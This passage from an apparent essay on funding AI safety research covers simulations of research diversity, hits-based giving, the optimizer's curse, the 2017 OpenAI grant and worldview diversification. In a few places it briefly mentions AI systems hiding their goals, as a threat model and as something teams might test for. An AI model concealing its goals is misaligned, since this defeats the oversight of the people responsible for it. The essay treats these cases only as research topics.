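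The followers' poor results are also suspect. Under the published rule, a follower should move to an unvisited square when no visited square nearby is better. In the simulations, many instead went in circles over visited squares. Later modellers traced this to a programming error, and argued that deliberately seeking novelty need not be the best strategy. The landscape is also unusually easy to search, because research uses no resources, each visit reveals an approach's exact value, and every uphill path leads to one of the two peaks.

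Other models also support some variety. Devezer, Nardin and colleagues (2018), in *Scientific discovery in a model-centric framework*, simulated scientists looking for the correct statistical model of their data. In their simulations, a mixture of research strategies gave the best balance between finding the truth early, keeping it once found and getting reproducible results. *Better than Best* found that, on more rugged landscapes, groups whose members copy any better solution can outperform groups whose members always copy the best one, where the current best solution spreads too fast.

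A field may have trouble keeping its risk-takers, however. *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* (O'Connor, 2019) simulated 100 laboratories, the most successful of which trained the founders of new ones. Fierce competition helped risk-takers because a few of them succeeded spectacularly. But if their students could not repeat that success, cautious laboratories tended to take over. A funder who wants risky work may therefore have to keep looking for new people to do it, rather than rely on successful risk-takers to train their successors.

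### When everyone asks the same AI

Researchers who have never met can still converge if they all take advice from the same AI system. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, August 2026) simulates what this might do to a scientific community.

In one type of landscape used to model research problems, the value of one choice depends on others. Suppose a new dataset and a new method of analysis work well together, but each is useless alone. A team that changes one thing at a time and keeps only improvements will never adopt both. Problems with more of these dependencies have more ways for a team to get stuck.

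Fazelpour and colleagues simulated 100 teams that each make 20 yes-or-no choices and can change only some of them without help. In each round, a team may copy its most successful neighbour, try a change of its own or ask an AI for advice. The AI can advise on ten of the choices, such as those about data analysis, but not the other ten, such as how to involve patients in a trial. The study compared three kinds of advice with having no AI, and ran each combination of settings 1,000 times.

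Under **uniform advice**, the AI told every team to copy the ten choices of whichever team was doing best. This reduced the variety of approaches by about 25 percent on average. It reliably improved the final results only when the AI's half of the problem was nearly independent of the other half and teams used the AI in moderation. When the two halves were more closely connected, it helped little at best and did harm if teams used it often. It nearly always produced quick early gains, but for teams that could change 15 of the 20 choices themselves, these often turned into losses by the end.

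With randomised advice, the AI picks a team at random from the top tenth and passes on that team's choices. This helped in the same circumstances as uniform advice, but it could not solve the underlying problem that what suited one team might not suit another.

With personalised advice, the AI finds the one change that would most improve a particular team's work. This helped across a much wider range of problems, and at low rates of use it preserved or slightly increased variety.

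The good results for personalised advice depend on the generous assumptions that the AI knows everything about a team's work and the exact effect of every change it considers. Making the AI sometimes recommend a random change lowered its performance only slightly, but teams in the model also recognise bad advice immediately, so they waste one round on it. In AI safety, a team might follow bad advice for years because no test would expose it. The model also leaves out competition for credit and unequal access to AI.

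There is some evidence of convergence in practice. For example, Chen and colleagues' AI agents tried a narrow range of methods. Singer and Garzino Demo think the remedy is to build teams of AI agents that differ in their assumptions and methods. Their case relies partly on models by Zollman and by Weisberg and Muldoon, so the objections to those models weaken it too. Still, a funder who pays for five teams of AI agents should check whether the teams' assumptions and methods actually differ.

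### What a funder can do

These models give a funder reason to protect some groups from an early consensus. AI safety researchers are probably closer to a fully connected network than to a ring, since many of them read the same forums and depend on the same few donors. A discouraging result from a leading laboratory could therefore lead researchers to abandon an agenda quickly. When DeepMind's interpretability team moved most of its effort away from sparse autoencoders, for example, a funder could have paid one or two other groups to continue working on them for a fixed period and check the team's reasons. The groups would need enough people to make progress, and should see all the evidence against their agenda. The funder should agree with them beforehand on what results would end the grant.

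Waiting to compare results can also help. Four teams worked separately to turn the Event Horizon Telescope's data into an image of a black hole. They used different methods and compared their images only at the end. Because they had not influenced one another, their agreement was stronger evidence that the image was right. A funder could ask several teams to test an AI model for hidden goals and report their conclusions before seeing one another's. This takes weeks or months, whereas keeping whole research agendas separate could take years.

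Partial lotteries are useful when reviewers share tastes. The funder rejects clearly weak proposals, accepts any outstanding ones and draws lots among the rest. In the public round that endorsed 91 applicants and funded 33 projects, the organisers could have funded the ten best and drawn the other 23 from the remaining 81, giving each a 28 percent chance. They could also have weighted the draw towards proposals that reviewers preferred. A lottery is less valuable if reviewers can tell which of the 81 are better, so it works best when they disagree or their scores are nearly equal. It also cannot fund an agenda that nobody has proposed.

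Funders cannot use any of these models to decide which agendas to protect, how many, or for how long. Nobody has fitted the models to data from AI safety, and a "round" has no fixed length in months. In Zollman's model, every trial gives a noisy but unbiased measure of success, so a group that keeps testing both methods will eventually learn which is better. If a field's tests are misleading, more testing may only produce more misleading results. Delay also has a drawback that the models leave out, since AI companies will keep choosing safety methods while researchers disagree.

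## Hits-based giving and the problem of inflated estimates

A funder that protects unpopular agendas will pay for a lot of work that fails. Holden Karnofsky defended this kind of giving in a 2016 essay for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which he then ran. He wrote that the funder was willing to support projects more than 90 percent likely to fail if their expected value was high enough.

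Karnofsky compared two $1 million grants, one certain to prevent 500 premature deaths and the other with a 10 percent chance of preventing 5,000 and a 90 percent chance of achieving nothing. Their expected values are equal, but Karnofsky suspected that the best grants are usually long shots, because philanthropy is a "hits business" in which a few enormous successes account for much of the good and make up for many failures. He called funding such long shots hits-based giving.

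### What a funder of long shots does differently

Karnofsky thought that much of the usual advice about giving would rule out the biggest successes. Good evidence takes time and money to produce, so an idea that already has it has probably attracted other funders. Following expert opinion also tends to steer funders away from neglected work. He thought it a bad sign if no expert agreed with a grant, but he was willing to side with a minority. He wanted to back strong leaders with few conditions, and to leave most decisions to the staff member who knew the subject best, because a compromise among many people is rarely bold. He also accepted some risk of conflicts of interest, because many of the people whose judgement he most valued were his friends.

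Karnofsky's evidence was mainly historical. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for agricultural research that led to the Green Revolution, which people often credit with saving over a billion lives. Katharine McCormick was the sole funder of crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. Conservative donors spent years funding a legal movement whose success nobody could have predicted, and it changed the American legal profession. Karnofsky chose these cases for the size of their effects, whether or not the effects were good.

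Karnofsky acknowledged that successes are easier to remember than failures, but argued that the donors in his examples were already among the most prominent philanthropists in their fields, so he had not picked them from a huge number of possibilities. This reduces the concern a little, but nobody has counted how many comparable bets by comparable donors failed, and without that number the examples show only that large hits are possible.

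The current version of the argument, Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, is more cautious. It keeps the example of 500 and 5,000 deaths but adds that the funder's models and intuitions are probably too optimistic more often than too pessimistic. This can be a practical reason to choose a safer grant even when a riskier one is estimated to do more good. Coefficient Giving still doesn't require strong evidence, but it now declines a project if it isn't sure what success would look like.

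Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, has also changed his mind about how risky good grants are. In a 2025 article for the Stanford Social Innovation Review, he recalled expecting them to form a "barbell", with well-tested health programmes at one end and long shots at the other. Grants in the middle seemed to carry some risk and give slow feedback, without the chance of a huge success. He now thinks excellent grants exist at every level of risk, partly because the funder's work on housing policy went so well. A grant's high chance of failure is therefore tolerable but isn't evidence that the grant is good.

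### One long shot or many

Karnofsky's example gives a reason to fund a long shot, but it doesn't show how many to fund. Suppose 100 proposals each ask for $1 million. One would prevent 50,000 deaths, the rest would achieve nothing, and nobody knows which one is the hit. Each proposal has an expected value of 500 deaths prevented. A funder with $10 million would have a 10 percent chance of funding the hit by backing ten proposals, or a 1 percent chance by giving everything to one.

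If the successful project could use ten times the money to prevent ten times as many deaths, both plans would prevent 5,000 deaths on average. If it can't use more than $1 million, backing ten projects is ten times as good as backing one.

The case for backing ten proposals depends on the funder being unable to reliably predict which one will be the hit. If an expert could identify it, the funder should pay for that proposal and spend the other $9 million elsewhere. The case also depends on heavy-tailed outcomes, where a few extreme results supply a large part of the total. If every proposal would prevent between 450 and 550 deaths, the funder would have no reason to tolerate frequent failure and would lose little by picking any proposal that could use the money.

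Returns in venture capital are heavy-tailed. Roughly two-thirds of venture financings lose money, and about 4 percent return more than ten times the investment. A donor who made five grants with those odds would have an 82 percent chance of funding no big successes, compared with 13 percent for a donor who made fifty. That risk alone does not give a risk-neutral donor a reason to spread grants, but starting with many small grants lets a donor see which projects do well and give those more, as Coefficient Giving did with American campaigners for more house building.

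Hits-based funders still believe they have some ability to predict which grants will succeed. Coefficient Giving says that past performance predicts future results, and it looks for people with excellent records. The more it trusts those records, the stronger the case for giving the best people a few large grants, like the one to Resolution. Funding many long shots makes the most sense for newcomers and new ideas, which have no record to check.

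### Why the best-looking proposal disappoints

A funder who ranks long shots by expected value will also tend to overestimate the one that comes first. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that this happens even if the estimates are unbiased, meaning that their errors average out to zero. A proposal can come first because it is good or because the grantmaker happened to overrate it, and choosing the highest estimate selects for both.

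Suppose 20 proposals are equally good, and the errors in a grantmaker's estimates are independent and normally distributed. The highest estimate will be about 1.9 standard deviations too high on average. If each proposal is really worth 10 units of risk reduction and the errors have a standard deviation of 4, the top-ranked proposal will appear to be worth about 17.5 units on average. The first four values below are from Smith and Winkler, and the last comes from the same calculation.

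| Equally good proposals | Average overestimate of the top one, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 20 | 1.87 |

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a short proof that covers unequal proposals too. Call the estimates V and the true values μ. The grantmaker picks proposal a, which has the highest estimate, while b is really the best. Then

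V_a − μ_a ≥ V_a − μ_b ≥ V_b − μ_b.

The first step holds because b is at least as good as a, and the second because a has the highest estimate. The last term is the error on one fixed proposal, which averages zero, so the error on the chosen proposal averages zero or more.

Real differences in quality weaken the optimizer's curse, though by less than Smith and Winkler first reported. For three options spaced one standard deviation apart, they first gave an average overestimate of 0.22 standard deviations, then corrected it to 0.54 in 2007. In that example, the grantmaker would still choose the best option 73 percent of the time. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated a choice among charities 10,000 times and found that the charity that looked best generally saved fewer lives than estimated, with an overestimate of around 25 percent.

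Long shots are especially vulnerable to the optimizer's curse, the tendency for the option with the highest estimate to be overestimated, because a grantmaker can easily be wrong by a factor of ten about a small probability. Errors that affect all the proposals equally don't add to the curse. For example, a grantmaker who is wrong about when powerful AI will arrive may overrate all the proposals designed for that date, but choosing the top one among them doesn't make the error worse.

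### Shrinking the estimates

The remedy is to treat each estimate as noisy evidence and pull it towards a prior, which is what the grantmaker would have expected of such a proposal before examining it. If both the true values and the errors follow bell curves, the corrected estimate is

m + w(V − m), where w = t² ÷ (t² + s²).

Here m is the average true value of comparable proposals, t is the standard deviation of their true values, and s is the standard deviation of the errors in the estimates. Smith and Winkler proved that someone who chooses by corrected estimates will not be disappointed on average if the prior is right.

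Suppose comparable proposals are worth 10 on average, with a standard deviation of 4. A familiar project is estimated at 14, with an error of 2, and a long shot at 20, with an error of 6. The familiar project keeps 80 percent of its apparent advantage over the average, for a corrected value of 13.2. The long shot keeps only 31 percent, for a corrected value of about 13.1, so its six-unit lead over the familiar project disappears.

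When every estimate is equally noisy and has the same prior, shrinking them leaves the ranking unchanged. Under constant returns, the planner with 100 researchers would still put everyone on agenda A. Under diminishing returns, shrinking favours spreading because it narrows the gaps between agendas. With logarithmic returns and prospects of 0.5 and 0.2, the best division was 71 people on A and 29 on B. If the planner moves both estimates halfway to their average of 0.35, they become 0.425 and 0.275, and the best division is about 61 and 39.

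A bell-shaped prior does not fit the heavy-tailed world that Karnofsky described, though. Suppose one project in 100 is worth 100, the rest are worth nothing, and estimates have a standard error of 25. A project estimated at 75 then has about a 36 percent chance of being the hit, so its corrected value is 36. A bell curve with the same average and spread would give 11. But a project estimated at 50 has a corrected value of only 1, compared with nearly 8 under the bell curve. A funder should therefore be very sceptical of moderately high estimates but take the highest ones more seriously than a bell curve would suggest, provided it knows roughly how large its errors are.

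Ben-Haim asks where the necessary probabilities would come from. A funder could estimate them from its own past grants. Smith and Winkler used a version of this called hierarchical Bayesian analysis. So did a statistician who independently reached similar conclusions and described the history in *The optimizer’s curse* (2026). This approach works for a health charity with hundreds of measured results. In AI safety, funders know what they expected from their grants but rarely know how much risk the grants removed.

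A second opinion can help correct an inflated estimate even when the funder has no prior. If another grantmaker assesses the winning proposal without seeing the first estimate, the new estimate does not contain the same lucky error. Grantmakers' time is scarce, so a funder might do this only for its largest grants.

### Scientists who could afford to fail

In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the US National Institutes of Health to fund three projects. Reviewers liked two and advised him to drop the third, a method for altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. He spent most of the money on it anyway, and it led to a Nobel Prize in 2007.

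*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso 2009; final version 2011) tested whether scientists make more such discoveries when failure is less dangerous. It studied scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private funder that appointed them for about five years and let them change direction freely. The first review was lenient, and scientists who lost their appointment kept some funding for two more years. A typical NIH grant lasted three to five years, paid for a specified project and was hard to renew after a failure.

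HHMI does not choose people at random, so Azoulay and colleagues needed a comparison group of similar talent. They began with 73 HHMI investigators appointed between 1993 and 1995, and 393 scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers and relied mainly on NIH funding. After removing people with no close counterpart in the other group, they had 69 HHMI investigators and 348 prize winners. They gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled the HHMI investigators, then compared how each group's output changed after the appointments.

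HHMI support increased the number of papers by 39 percent and almost doubled the number among the most-cited 1 percent. It also led the scientists to publish 35 percent more failures, meaning papers that were cited less, relative to other papers of the same year, than anything they had published before their appointment. If HHMI had merely picked rising stars, one would expect more hits but not more failures. The selection panels may still have recognised people who were about to take risks anyway.

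HHMI scientists also had generous budgets, and per dollar they published no more papers than NIH grantees did. The results support giving exceptional people time and freedom, but don't show that this is a cheaper way to get discoveries. They also don't favour many small grants over a few large ones, because HHMI backed a small elite and let each person try several ideas. The benefits took four to five years to appear, which is a serious drawback for a funder who expects transformative AI sooner.

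### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

Coefficient Giving names several of its own hits. It began funding David Baker's work on protein design in 2017, and Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, though partly for a protein designed in 2003. Campaigns it funded against battery cages won promises from more than 2,700 companies. It also names disappointments, such as research on genetically altering mosquitoes, which has not yet saved lives, and advocacy for pandemic preparedness, which won little of the public money it sought. The funder chose these examples and doesn't say how many attempts it has made, so readers can't work out its success rate from them.

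Berger's example from AI safety is early support for the training programme that became MATS. More than 80 percent of the hundreds of people it trained went on to work in AI safety and security. Some would have done so anyway, and the figure doesn't measure how much their work reduced AI risk.

The funder's most disputed long shot was a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory. Open Philanthropy (2017) said it was willing to invest a lot for a small chance of very large impact. It expected most of the benefit to come from a partnership in which Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and help oversee its work on safety and governance. It reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably be extraordinarily important, and a close relationship with it would be more useful than any one line of research.

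The same document disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised the funder and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman (2017) wrote that the grant was larger than all the funder's other AI safety grants combined, and thought OpenAI was mainly gaining the approval of a prominent safety funder.

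Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, after Daniela Amodei had helped found Anthropic. In November 2023 the board, which by then included a former Open Philanthropy analyst, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned within days, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him left.

Critics have since argued that the grant sped up a dangerous race, encouraged safety-minded people to build more capable AI, and bought influence that failed when it was needed. Its defenders reply that $30 million was a low price for a board seat at such a company, and that OpenAI gave more attention to alignment as a result. Someone who reviewed the funder's correspondence from the time concluded that OpenAI would certainly have existed without the grant and would probably have raised money elsewhere sooner. In a January 2023 interview (Patel, 2023), Karnofsky called it highly debatable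 whether OpenAI was a negative force, and said that a large part of the grant's purpose was to gain a role in OpenAI's early decisions.

Nine years later, people who know the case well still disagree about whether the grant did good or harm. Karnofsky's example leaves out the possibility of harm, because in it a failed grant achieves nothing. If a grant with a 10 percent chance of preventing 5,000 deaths also has an 8 percent chance of causing 5,000, its expected value falls from 500 deaths prevented to 100. Both the 2016 essay and the current statement tell grantmakers to consider the worst plausible case, and in AI safety that case can be as extreme as the best one.

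### Telling a sound long shot from a bad grant

A single result reveals little about whether a grant was a good bet, since sound and foolish long shots both usually fail. Karnofsky suggested looking at whether the grantmaker admits uncertainty, knows the strongest objections and avoids deceiving anyone. These are reasonable minimum standards, but an honest, well-read person can still overrate an idea, particularly if the people they consult are friends who share their assumptions.

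A funder learns more by asking why nobody else has funded the project. Karnofsky warned that other funders may have declined it for good reasons, and the optimizer's curse supports his warning. If ten funders independently assess a worthless project, the highest estimate will be about 1.5 standard deviations too high on average, and one enthusiastic funder is enough to pay for it. A funder should be less worried if the others never looked at the project, or if they turned it down for reasons unrelated to its merits, such as a rule against political work.

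Before making a grant, the grantmaker should also write down how the project could succeed, how likely that is, what harm it could do and what early result would end the funding. Coefficient Giving's staff forecast their grants' chances of success and track the results. Suppose they give each of 20 independent grants a 10 percent chance of a hit, and none succeeds. That would happen 12 percent of the time if the forecasts were right and 67 percent of the time if the true chance were 2 percent, so the staff should trust their forecasts somewhat less. After 50 grants without a hit, those figures would be 0.5 and 36 percent, and the staff would have strong reason to think their forecasts were inflated.

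Few AI safety grants will produce an undisputed hit or failure in time for this test. Funders can instead forecast events that will happen sooner, such as whether a method will work on a larger model or whether another team will reproduce a result. Comparing those forecasts with what happened would show whether a grantmaker is habitually too optimistic. It is a weaker check on the grantmaker's theory of how AI becomes dangerous, because a project can meet every milestone and still address the wrong problem.

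## Worldview diversification

Worldview diversification is the practice of dividing a budget among several sets of beliefs that lead to different choices of cause. No grant will test these beliefs, so a grantmaker can forecast every milestone correctly and still fund the wrong cause. For example, someone who thinks chickens matter morally will support different charities from someone who does not, and neither can expect an experiment to settle the question.

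Karnofsky's *Worldview Diversification* (2016) explained why Open Philanthropy supported global health, farm animals and the prevention of global catastrophes together. He used "worldview" to mean a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours a certain kind of giving. The beliefs can be about facts, values or method, such as how far to trust a calculation whose inputs are mostly guesses.

Farm animals show how much can depend on a choice of worldview. In 2016 the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated that its top charity prevented the loss of one year of human life for about $100. Karnofsky estimated that campaigns against battery cages spared 200 hens per dollar. If each hen then lives two years that are a quarter better, a dollar buys the equivalent of 100 years of hen life. Someone who values a year of a hen's life as much as a year of a person's should think the campaigns do about 10,000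 times as much good per dollar as the charity. Someone who values the person's year 100 times as much should still think the campaigns do 100 times as much good, and someone who thinks hens do not matter should think the campaigns are worthless. Few plausible views of how much a hen's life matters make the campaigns and the charity roughly equal.

Karnofsky accepted that there is a case against diversifying. With perfect information, one worldview would probably turn out far better than the rest, and a risk-neutral funder could bet on its best guess because a philanthropist doesn't go bankrupt by doing no good. He still favored diversifying because he thought that several worldviews might each look best after more reflection, that their expected values were roughly similar, and that returns within each one diminished steeply.

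### Ten worldviews and one budget

For causes such as farm animal welfare and AI risk, Karnofsky guessed that ten times as much money would do only about twice as much good. The footnotes to *Worldview diversification* apply this to ten worldviews, one of which is five times as good as each of the others. If the funder splits its budget evenly, the best worldview yields 5 units of good and the other nine yield 1 each, for a total of 14. If the funder puts everything into the best one, its funding rises tenfold but its yield only doubles, to 10.

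An even split beats going all in, but the funder can do better than either. Suppose the good done grows with money raised to the power a. Since 10^a = 2, a is about 0.301. Marginal returns are then equal when the favourite gets

5^(1/(1 − a)) = 10

times as much as each other worldview. The favourite's share is 10/19, or about 53 percent, each of the others gets about 5 percent, and the total is 15.7. The table gives the results for other leads.

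| How many times as good the favourite is | All on the favourite | Even split | Best split | Favourite's share of the best split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 11 | 11.2 | 23% |
| 5 | 10 | 14 | 15.7 | 53% |
| 10 | 20 | 19 | 24.5 | 75% |
| 100 | 200 | 109 | 201.7 | 99% |

When the favourite is 100 times as good as the other causes, the best split does less than 1 percent better than putting everything into it, and the cost of hiring staff for nine more causes would probably use up that gain. Karnofsky likewise limited the argument to worldviews of reasonably similar expected value.

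Another footnote adds hidden mistakes to the example with a fivefold lead. One of the ten worldviews, nobody knows which, is really worth 1,000 units, and another is worth nothing. Putting everything into the favourite now yields about 208 units on average, while an even split yields at least 1,008. Diversifying looks nearly five times as good instead of 1.4 times, but only because the new assumption almost eliminates the favourite's lead. Every worldview has the same one-in-ten chance of being worth 1,000, so the favourite is worth 104 on average and each of the others 100.8. The example supports research equally well, since a funder who discovered which worldview was worth 1,000 could put everything there and get 2,000.

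### An agreement behind a veil of ignorance

Expected value requires a common measure of good, and Karnofsky doubted that one always exists, so he offered another argument that doesn't need one. In this thought experiment, each worldview belongs to a different person, and no amount of reflection would make these people agree. One of them will receive a fortune, and they negotiate over how the recipient should spend it before they know who that will be. Karnofsky adapted this idea from the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance".

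Suppose ten people have equal chances of winning the fortune, and each cause has the same steep curve as before. If the winner spends everything on one cause, it gets 2 units of good by the winner's own standard and the others get nothing, so each person can expect 0.2 units beforehand. If the ten agree to split the money evenly, each is sure of 1 unit. The agreement halves the good done for the winner's cause, but before the winner is known, everyone can expect five times as much.

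This argument needs diminishing returns too. If returns were constant, the winner's cause would get 10 units, each person could expect 1 unit with or without the agreement, and only risk-averse people would have a reason to sign. The agreement is also imaginary, so a donor who already has the money and feels sure of their values may not see why it should bind them. Karnofsky thought this kind of reasoning was especially useful to people without a solid framework for comparing how much good different options would do.

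### Footholds and track records

Karnofsky's remaining arguments are practical. A funder that employs people in several causes can expand quickly in any of them if its views change. Suppose a funder's main cause yields 1 unit of good a year, and there is a 20 percent chance that in five years a second cause will turn out to be twice as good. Without a team in the second cause, the funder would then need three years to build one and would lose 3 units in that time. A small team that takes 5 percent of the budget until then gives up 0.25 units, even if its own work achieves nothing, and saves 0.6 on average. The team is worth having as long as the chance of a switch is more than about 8 percent. This is a good reason to keep a small team in the second cause, but not to give that cause half the budget.

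Working in several causes also makes a funder's record easier to judge, both for the funder and for outsiders. If a funder backs one cause with a 20 percent chance of a great success, it will probably have nothing to show even if its judgement is sound. If it backs ten such causes, the chance of having no successes falls to 11 percent, so having none would be a reason to doubt its judgement. Karnofsky conceded that the benefit is limited, because ten bets are still few and the same people make them all in much the same way.

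### Values without a common scale

Coefficient Giving's current statement, *Worldview Diversification*, leaves out the 2016 essay's arguments about the veil of ignorance and track records, and reorders the rest. The 2016 essay began with expected value, but Coefficient Giving now says the most compelling case comes from moral philosophy, because its worldviews may be incommensurable, meaning that no shared scale can measure them all. The four worldviews it names focus on measurable gains in people's health and wellbeing, the prevention of global catastrophes, scientific and technological progress, and animal welfare. AI safety falls mainly under global catastrophes, so most of this debate concerns how much money the field should get, and only indirectly how the field should divide it.

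Averaging does not get around incommensurability, because the result depends on the unit. Suppose a donor thinks it equally likely that a person matters as much as 100 chickens or as much as a billion. Measured in human lives, a chicken is worth about 0.005 on average, so saving 201 chickens is better than saving one person. Measured in chicken lives, a person is worth about 500 million on average, so saving the person is far better than saving 201 chickens. The donor's beliefs are the same in both calculations, and no evidence about chickens could determine which unit to use.

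Coefficient Giving admits that incommensurability is controversial and that dividing money this way will not maximise good by any single standard. It sets shares largely by how credible it finds each worldview, without an exact formula. In an early plan, it expected to put at least half of the available money into improving the long-term future and about a tenth into well-evidenced charity. In an interview quoted in *Statistical foundations for worldview diversification*, Alexander Berger said that he trusts philosophy a little less than some people do, so he does not see the lack of a rigorous justification as a devastating objection.

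That is a reasonable attitude for someone who must spend the money anyway. But it makes the policy hard to criticise, since a funder that rejects every common measure can defend almost any division. Diminishing returns at least give a reason to prefer one division to another.

### Small donors, boundaries and fixed budgets

Landsburg's case for giving to a single charity is compatible with this, because it concerns gifts too small to change marginal returns. Karnofsky did not recommend worldview diversification to someone giving $100 or even $100,000 a year, or to anyone highly confident that one cause is far better than the rest. *Should we give to more than one charity?* (Snowden, 2019) likewise concluded that the most persuasive reasons for splitting donations apply to large grantmaking institutions.

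A donor whose values are incommensurable may be unable to say which charity is better, in which case Landsburg's argument does not apply. But this alone does not favour splitting, since giving everything to either charity may be just as defensible.

Critics have also questioned how the funder divides worldviews. It used to distinguish people who care mainly about the long-term future, people who care about humans and animals in the near term, and people who care only about humans in the near term. In 2024 a philosopher who supports diversification argued that the human-only view lacks a good foundation, because someone who simply wants to reduce present suffering has no reason to leave animals out. The philosopher proposed three other aims: reducing suffering, increasing humanity's capacities by reliable means, and backing long shots with enormous potential. Global health would belong under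 the second aim, since healthy people go on to help others.

The proposal turns much of the moral disagreement into a factual one about how far to trust speculative estimates and how much good healthier people do for others. One critic replied that it would also change which health projects the funder supports, because a funder that wanted to increase humanity's capacities might spend more on education and favour the people most able to contribute. Others thought it missed that people give to such charities mainly because they value saving lives for its own sake.

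How a funder draws the boundaries between worldviews can also directly change how much funding each one gets. If a funder splits its budget evenly among ten worldviews, dividing one of them into two near-copies raises its combined share from 10 to 18 percent. The funder can avoid this by giving each worldview a share in proportion to its credibility, since the two copies would then split the original's credibility between them.

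Sempere (2023) argued in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* that fixed yearly budgets can leave every cause worse off than if they could lend to each other. Suppose health and animal welfare each get a fixed sum every year. This year the health team has to turn down a $1 million project worth 10 units by its own measure, while the animal team funds one worth 2 by its own. Next year the health team funds a project worth 5, and the animal team turns down one worth 3. If the animal team had lent the health team $1 million this year and got it back the next, health would have gained 5 units and animal welfare 1.

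Sempere accepts that trading could fix this, but regards it as a patch, since the terms would depend on which side bargained harder. He would prefer the funder to estimate how much it values outcomes in different areas, and then equalise marginal returns across areas and years. He acknowledges that such estimates are very rudimentary for speculative work on the long-term future. A loan does not require them, because each team can judge by its own measure whether it would gain, though the teams would need some foresight about next year's projects.

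Stable budgets help specialist staff plan, and they spare the funder from comparing every grant with every other cause. A funder with a large endowment could keep stable budgets and still let each team save money in years with few good grant opportunities or draw on its future budget in years with many.

### Bargaining between moral views

Philosophers study a more general version of this problem called moral uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which moral theory is right. The most popular approach treats it like uncertainty about facts. You score each option under each theory, weight the scores by your confidence in the theories, and choose the option with the highest average.

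Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, apply this to Jane, who wants to give away her fortune. Jane has 60 percent confidence in a theory on which a dollar for deworming children does five times as much good as a dollar for local soup kitchens, and 40 percent confidence in a theory that reverses the ratio. If she gives d percent of her money to deworming, the average score is

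0.6(100 + 4d) + 0.4(500 − 4d) = 260 + 0.8d.

Every dollar given to deworming raises the score, so the soup kitchens get nothing. Kaczmarek and colleagues prefer to split the money 60–40, in line with Jane's confidence. They propose that each theory should "own" its share and be free to trade with the others, an idea one of them explored earlier in *Wheeling and dealing* (Plant, 2022). They would apply this approach even to a donor too small to affect any charity's marginal returns, so they disagree with Landsburg on this point.

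Trade matters when a proportional split would defeat itself. Suppose Jane is torn equally between a theory that wants more people to be born and one that wants fewer. Half of her money would pay for fertility treatment and the other half for contraception, and the effects would cancel out. But both theories also approve of malaria nets. If f, c and m are the shares that go to fertility, contraception and malaria nets, the theories' scores are

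10f − 10c + 3m and −10f + 10c + 3m.

An even split between fertility and contraception gives each theory 0, while spending everything on nets gives each 3. Kaczmarek and colleagues choose the deal with a rule devised by the mathematician John Nash. The rule multiplies together each side's gain over what it would get without a deal, and picks the option with the highest product. Here that means spending everything on nets.

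Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, had already studied a version of Nash's rule in which confidence in each theory affects its bargaining power. With two theories, it picks the option with the highest value of

(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂,

where u₁ and u₂ are the option's scores, d₁ and d₂ are the scores if the theories fail to agree, and p₁ and p₂ are the degrees of confidence in them. The published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), relates this to the "moral parliament" that Nick Bostrom and others proposed, in which theories act as delegates. Under a simple majority vote, a theory with 51 percent of the delegates could take the whole budget. Bargaining gives smaller parties some influence.

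If two theories each favor spending all the money on their own cause, and neither cause would get any without a deal, the formula gives each cause a share equal to its theory's p. Multiplying all of a theory's scores by a positive constant doesn't change the shares, so the theories need no common scale, and a cause doesn't get a larger share merely because its theory assigns it astronomical importance.

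That is an advantage only if there is no common scale. In the example of ten worldviews held with equal confidence, the formula gives each a tenth of the money and does not account for the favourite's fivefold lead. If the lead is real, the funder gets 14 units instead of 15.7.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that bargaining is inferior to at least one version of averaging. One reason is that the result of bargaining depends on how a person groups their decisions. Suppose someone is torn between two theories and must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to homeless people or to preventing extinction. One choice matters a lot only under the first theory, and the other only under the second. If the person settles each choice separately, bargaining amounts to flipping a coin for each. If they settle both together, they can follow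 each theory on the choice that matters most under it. A foundation that bargained over each grant could therefore have a very different portfolio from one that bargained over its whole budget.

The other difficulty is that the formula ranks a 60–40 split of a fund equally with a weighted coin toss for all of it. Most people who want to split would be unhappy with the coin toss, so bargaining does not fully explain why they want to split.

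### How much applies to rival threat models

AI safety researchers who disagree about threat models mostly disagree about facts. One expects AI systems to hide their goals and another expects a small group to seize power with obedient AI, but both can estimate the chance of each catastrophe and how much a project would reduce it. Kaczmarek and colleagues point out that a gambler can measure every outcome at a casino in dollars, whereas rival moral theories may have no shared unit. Threat models are more like the gambler's bets, so a funder that trusts its probabilities can average across threat models and give the most promising work the largest share.

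Treating threat models as incommensurable would therefore waste money. With the steep curve in Karnofsky's example, giving each threat model an equal share loses 11 percent of the possible good when one is five times as promising as the others, and 22 percent when it is ten times as promising.

Disagreements about method are harder to average. Suppose one researcher trusts experiments on today's models and distrusts long arguments about superintelligence, while another thinks the experiments reveal little about systems that nobody has built. If a funder averaged their probability estimates, the result would give weight to the kind of estimate the first researcher distrusts. *Can scientific communities profit from evaluative diversity* (2025) similarly argues that scientists with the same evidence may value an approach differently, because there may be no single way to assess it. A funder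 in this position has some reason to set up separate budgets, with reviewers who judge each kind of work by its own standards.

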